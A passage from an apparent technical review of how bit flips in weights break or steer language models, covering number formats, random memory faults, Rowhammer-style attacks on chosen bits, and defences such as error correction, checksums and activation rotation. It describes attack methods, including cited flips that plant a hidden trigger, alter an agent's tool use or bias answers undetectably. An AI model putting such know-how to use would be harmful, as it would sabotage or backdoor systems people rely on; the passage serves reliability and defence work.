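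Eight-bit integers (INT8) don't have this weakness. This format stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights have in common. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.10 is stored as 10. Flipping its top bit gives −118, so the weight becomes −1.18. That is a large change, but it stays within the format's range, so something in the network has to amplify it before the whole model fails. One possible amplifier is the input that the weight multiplies:

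change in output = change in weight × input

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) traced three single-bit failures in INT8 models and found a very active input channel behind each one.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Rank of the input channel by peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
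| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

In OPT-125M, the channel's values reached about 6 while most neighbouring channels stayed within 0.2 of zero, so the same error in a weight did at least 30 times as much damage in that channel.

Failures of this second kind also occur in BF16. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single bit flip lowered the accuracy of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models to below chance on two benchmarks, even though the changed weight stayed within the normal range for its layer.

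### Random faults

Memory errors are frequent across a large data centre but rare on any one chip. Ko and colleagues report that Meta trained a Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) and had 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware could not correct. That is one every 18 hours for the whole system, or about one every 34 years for each GPU.

To test the effect of uncorrected errors, Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of three BF16 models, with 100 runs at each error rate. The language models failed at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50, an image classifier, did. They suggest that transformers are more fragile because attention and the residual stream preserve and amplify errors.

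But the language models also have many more weights for a fault to hit. The expected number of weights whose first exponent bit flips is the number of weights times the error rate. We can use this expected number to estimate the chance of at least one such flip.

| Model | Share of bits flipped | Expected flips of a first exponent bit | Chance of at least one | What happened in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
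| ResNet-50 (26 million weights) | 10⁻⁸ | 0.26 | 23% | Most stayed fairly accurate, some collapsed |
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 | 93% | Most fell to near zero |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12 | 12% | Some collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 | 71% | Most collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 | 55% | Noticeable loss of accuracy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻⁹ | 8 | Over 99.9% | All fell to guessing |

The estimate ignores flips in activations, but it fits all three models well. An image classifier and a language model may therefore be about equally fragile per flipped exponent bit. If so, the number format explains most of these failures, and they are not evidence that the models depend on a few units.

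The INT8 results support this. Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the bits at random, 300,000 times the rate at which every BF16 run of Llama-3.1-8B failed. Qwen2.5-7B received about 15.7 million flips per trial, but its perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of 1,000 trials. In three other models, perplexity passed 100 in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials.

The same figures give a rough idea of how concentrated the remaining weakness is. Suppose that each failure comes from a single critical bit, and that the model has N of them. Then

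1 − (1 − 0.0003)^N = 0.034

which gives an N of about 115, out of some 52 billion bits in Qwen2.5-7B. For the other three models N would be between 3 and 7, but those estimates depend on one or two failed trials each.

Concentrating a function in a few units therefore makes harm from random faults rare but severe. About one random fault in 112,000 would hit one of the 71,680 weights behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's five critical units. If the same function were spread evenly over the network, every fault would do only a little damage.

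The average loss in accuracy can be small even when faults in one bit position do serious damage. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one fault at a time into three language models, mostly in the float16 format. Over 13 tasks, accuracy averaged across the models fell by at most about five percentage points. But when the fault hit the top exponent bit, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flips at any other bit position left it above 80%.

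Huang and colleagues found that models recover best from faults in integers, followed by float16, float32 and BF16. Differences between the formats may explain this order. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536 in float16 and by about 3 × 10³⁸ in float32 and BF16. Float32 has as many exponent bits as BF16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

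Within the last layer, faults in the down projection did the most harm, reducing accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points. Most of Qin's critical units are also in down projections, but random faults would rarely have hit those units. A simpler explanation is that a down projection adds its output directly to the residual stream, so nothing reduces the error first.

Mixture-of-experts models tolerate random faults in stored weights better than dense models do, because a fault in an unused expert has no effect. Such faults lowered accuracy on the ARC science questions by 0.7 points in Phi-3.5-MoE and by 1.4 points in the dense Phi model.

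Several faults at once seem to act independently. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the GPU's instructions while it ran six small language models. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any output token changed, so many abnormal runs may still have given a correct answer. The share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would make 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, of runs abnormal.

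### An intruder who can change a few bits

In some memory chips, accessing one row of cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program alter data it has no permission to write. The first neural networks researchers tested it on were image classifiers. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes an early study in which a Rowhammer attack could cut accuracy by up to 99%, even when the attacker knew nothing about the model.

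Later work shows how much the choice of bits matters. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped the sign bits of weights, which changes each weight by only twice its size. Flipping two chosen sign bits removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy, while flipping up to 100,000 at random did little harm to many of the 48 image networks they tested. A likely cause is that some filters near the input detect basic features such as edges, on which all later layers depend. The number format can't explain the difference, because the chosen and random flips both only reversed signs.

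Language models are also more vulnerable to chosen bit flips than to random ones. In eight INT8 models with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters, Liu and Chen raised perplexity above 100 with only 2 to 18 chosen flips, while millions of random flips usually did not. These counts are upper limits on the number needed, because a single flip could also make three of the models fail. Routing tokens through experts gives little protection against chosen flips. Galil and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% with two flips.

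Models differ greatly in how many such bits a search can find. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested three INT8 models. For each model, they used five methods to select 64 bits each, then flipped the bits one at a time. Perplexity reached 1,000 or more for 69 of the 320 selections in Llama-2-7B, 58 in Mistral-7B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B.

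Perplexity is a better basis than MMLU accuracy for comparing Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B here. The accuracy results seem to rank the models differently, because 120 selections at least halved Mistral-7B's accuracy but only two selections did so for Llama-2-7B. However, Llama-2-7B scored just 47.1% when intact, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing would lower its score by only 47%, which would not count as halving.

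Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 is more robust because its activations have less extreme outliers, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because Gemma-2 normalises the output of each block, which greatly reduced massive activations in Sun and colleagues' training experiments. This robustness does not extend to the whole Gemma family, since Qin and colleagues caused their most extreme collapse in the older Gemma-7B.

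Wang and colleagues also found that flips chosen on a public language model damaged image-and-text models built from it when applied at the same positions, with no new search. This fits Qin's finding that critical units stay the same through later training. An intruder may therefore be able to find a private model's weak points by studying the public model it was built from.

Most of these experiments simulate the flips in software. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to cause them in the memory of a real NVIDIA GPU, and it reduced model accuracy by up to 80%. But *GPUThor* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on GPUs could flip only tens of bits in each bank, a section of a memory chip. If an intruder has little control over which bits flip, the flips are much like random faults. When an INT8 model has about a hundred critical bits among 52 billion, a few dozen uncontrolled flips will almost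 certainly miss them. An intruder therefore benefits from the small number of critical bits only if they can identify those bits and flip them.

### Breaking a model and steering it

Most of these changes break the model in a way that is easy to notice. With the selection method that did the most harm to Llama-2-7B, 53 of the 64 flips made the model begin its answer with the same token, often a line break or blank space, for more than half of 1,140 questions. Regularly asking a few questions with known answers would reveal this, and reloading a clean copy of the weights would repair it. The harm would be the interruption and any wrong answers people relied on before the repair.

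With another method, at least 14 of the 64 flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half the questions, usually "A", but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such a bias.

Steering a model, which means changing one behaviour while leaving the rest intact, is much harder than breaking it. *BitHydra* (2025) studies changes that make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, while keeping the text plausible. Arbitrary bit flips often led to invalid numbers or garbled text instead. Still, a few flips can be enough to steer some networks. Liu and Chen cite one study in which a single flip gave a network a hidden response to a particular trigger, and another in which flips changed which tools a language-model agent used.

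Keystone neurons are poorly suited to targeted changes because they are active on every task, so altering them to change one behaviour would probably disturb all the others. A targeted change needs weights that strongly affect one behaviour and little else, such as those of the small group of neurons that Arora and colleagues used to change the state in a question about capitals. Qin and colleagues cite research indicating that safety training also depends on a small part of some models.

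So the units whose removal causes the worst collapse are mainly a reliability problem. Small circuits that each carry out a single function matter more for covert changes, and a model could contain them even if it would still work after losing any single unit.

### Someone who holds all the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can change every weight, and so can an intruder with full control of the computer that runs a private one. Having the network's function concentrated in a few hidden units adds little to what either can do, because they can retrain the whole model.

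Someone may also pass on an altered copy of a model that looks like the original. Changing a few weights leaves the file the same size and may not affect the model's score on any standard benchmark. But a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, will almost certainly change if even one bit does. The recipient can compare the copy's hash with the one the original developer published. This comparison detects small changes as reliably as large ones, so confining the change to a few weights doesn't make it harder to detect. The comparison can't show whether an openly modified version is safe, since that version is supposed to differ from the original.

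### A user who controls only the input

A user can't set a unit to zero or flip a stored bit, but could at most look for text that pushes critical units to unusual values. Massive activations are a poor target because they take nearly the same value on almost any text. Keystone neurons may be easier to influence if their values vary with the input. However, Ji and colleagues changed these neurons directly, so their results don't show whether any text could have the same effect.

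The input can still affect how well a damaged model performs, as the tests of pruned networks on unfamiliar data showed. Huang and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt helped. When a fault occurred while Phi-3.5-mini was generating the first token of its answer, the model scored 78.5% on ARC without examples and 81.8% with ten. The examples hardly changed its accuracy without faults.

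### Protecting a model and what it costs

The standard protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits calculated from the data. According to Ko and colleagues, current GPU memory has two extra bytes for every 32, or 6.25%. A common code corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but one faulty component in a memory chip can corrupt 32 bits at once, more than this code can repair. Error correction was enough to stop the earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, but *GPUThor* describes an attack aimed at GPUs with this protection.

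*RangeGuard* makes better use of the same two bytes by protecting only the approximate size of each number. It divides the possible values into ranges with short labels and stores error-correcting data for the labels. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the number's label no longer matches the stored data, and the memory controller replaces the number with a typical value from the original range. Small errors that keep a number in its range go uncorrected because they do little harm. Restoring a four-bit label takes eight extra bits, compared with at least 64 to restore a fully corrupted 32-bit number exactly.

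This removes most of the danger from exponent bits. It may be less effective against a change like the one in *SBFA*, which keeps the weight within its layer's normal range. A simple upper limit on weights would miss such a change, but narrower ranges might catch it.

Checksums can detect errors in a calculation. Suppose a matrix multiplication uses the weights 5 and 6 to turn the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4) into 17 and 39. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same weights gives 56, which equals 17 + 39. If a fault turns 39 into 55, the outputs add up to 72 and the totals no longer agree. This type of checksum can't detect a stored weight that changed before the calculation, because both totals use the wrong weight and still agree. *ReaLM* (2025) deals only with faults in computation and relies on error-correcting memory to protect stored data.

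The table compares the measured benefit and cost of several defences.

| Defence | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range labels (Ko and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B keeps its accuracy with one bit in a million flipped | No more memory than current error correction, but a new memory controller |
| Checksums on selected matrices (Huang and colleagues) | Recovers 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults | Covers about 31% of the matrix arithmetic; extra time not measured |
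| Generating the first token twice (Huang and colleagues) | Detects 82% of harmful faults | 3.4% longer wait for the first token |
| INT8 for down projections only (Huang and colleagues) | Raises Phi's ARC accuracy under faults from 81.8% to 83.0% | Lowers its accuracy without faults from 85.2% to 84.4% |
| Spreading out active channels (Liu and Chen) | Raises the number of chosen flips needed from 2–18 to at least 79 | 5% to 14% more time to process a prompt, and 0.5% to 10% more per generated token |

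On these figures, using INT8 for the down projections is not worthwhile. It lowers accuracy by 0.8 points when there is no fault and raises it by 1.2 points when there is one, so it would improve average accuracy only if faults affected more than about 39% of questions, and real faults are far rarer.

Liu and Chen's defence reduces concentration directly. It rotates the activations before each protected matrix and changes the weights to compensate, so the product is the same apart from rounding. In the simplest case, a pair of channels holding (a, 0) becomes (a/√2, a/√2). Over 4,096 channels, a single value of 1,000 is spread out as about 16 in each, so an error in any one weight does much less damage.

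To test whether the choice of channels matters, Liu and Chen applied the same amount of mixing to either the most active channels or randomly chosen ones. After 100 deliberately chosen flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.31 with the most active channels mixed and 181,000 with random channels mixed. This comparison is stronger evidence that active channels amplify errors than the three traced failures are, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Mixing the most active channels also prevented all failures in the random-flip trials. This is weak evidence that it helped the models that had failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials, but Qwen2.5-7B had failed 34 times.

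The rotated model computes the same function as the original, so it depends on the same signals, but these are now spread across multiple channels. The method also leaves some numbers unprotected, including the normalisation weights and the scales that INT8 weights share.

Training could make a network more robust, perhaps by preventing massive activations or simulating errors. However, *SANAI* (2026) points out that retraining with simulated errors needs training data and cannot restore weights that have already changed.

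Concentration can also reduce the overhead of protecting a network, because only a few weights need the strongest protection. Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the most vulnerable sign bits. *SANAI* protects only the high-order bits of the most fragile weights and stores the correction data in less sensitive weights, so it needs no extra memory.

By a rough calculation, protecting the five critical units of Llama-3-8B-Instruct could take little memory. If the units are channels of the residual stream, 71,680 weights produce them, and about 5.6 million weights in later attention and feed-forward blocks multiply them directly. A spare copy of all these weights would take about 11 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. The computer could regularly compare the two copies and repair any difference. But a flipped exponent bit could still make any of the other eight billion weights enormous,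 so a BF16 model would also need range limits or error-correcting memory.
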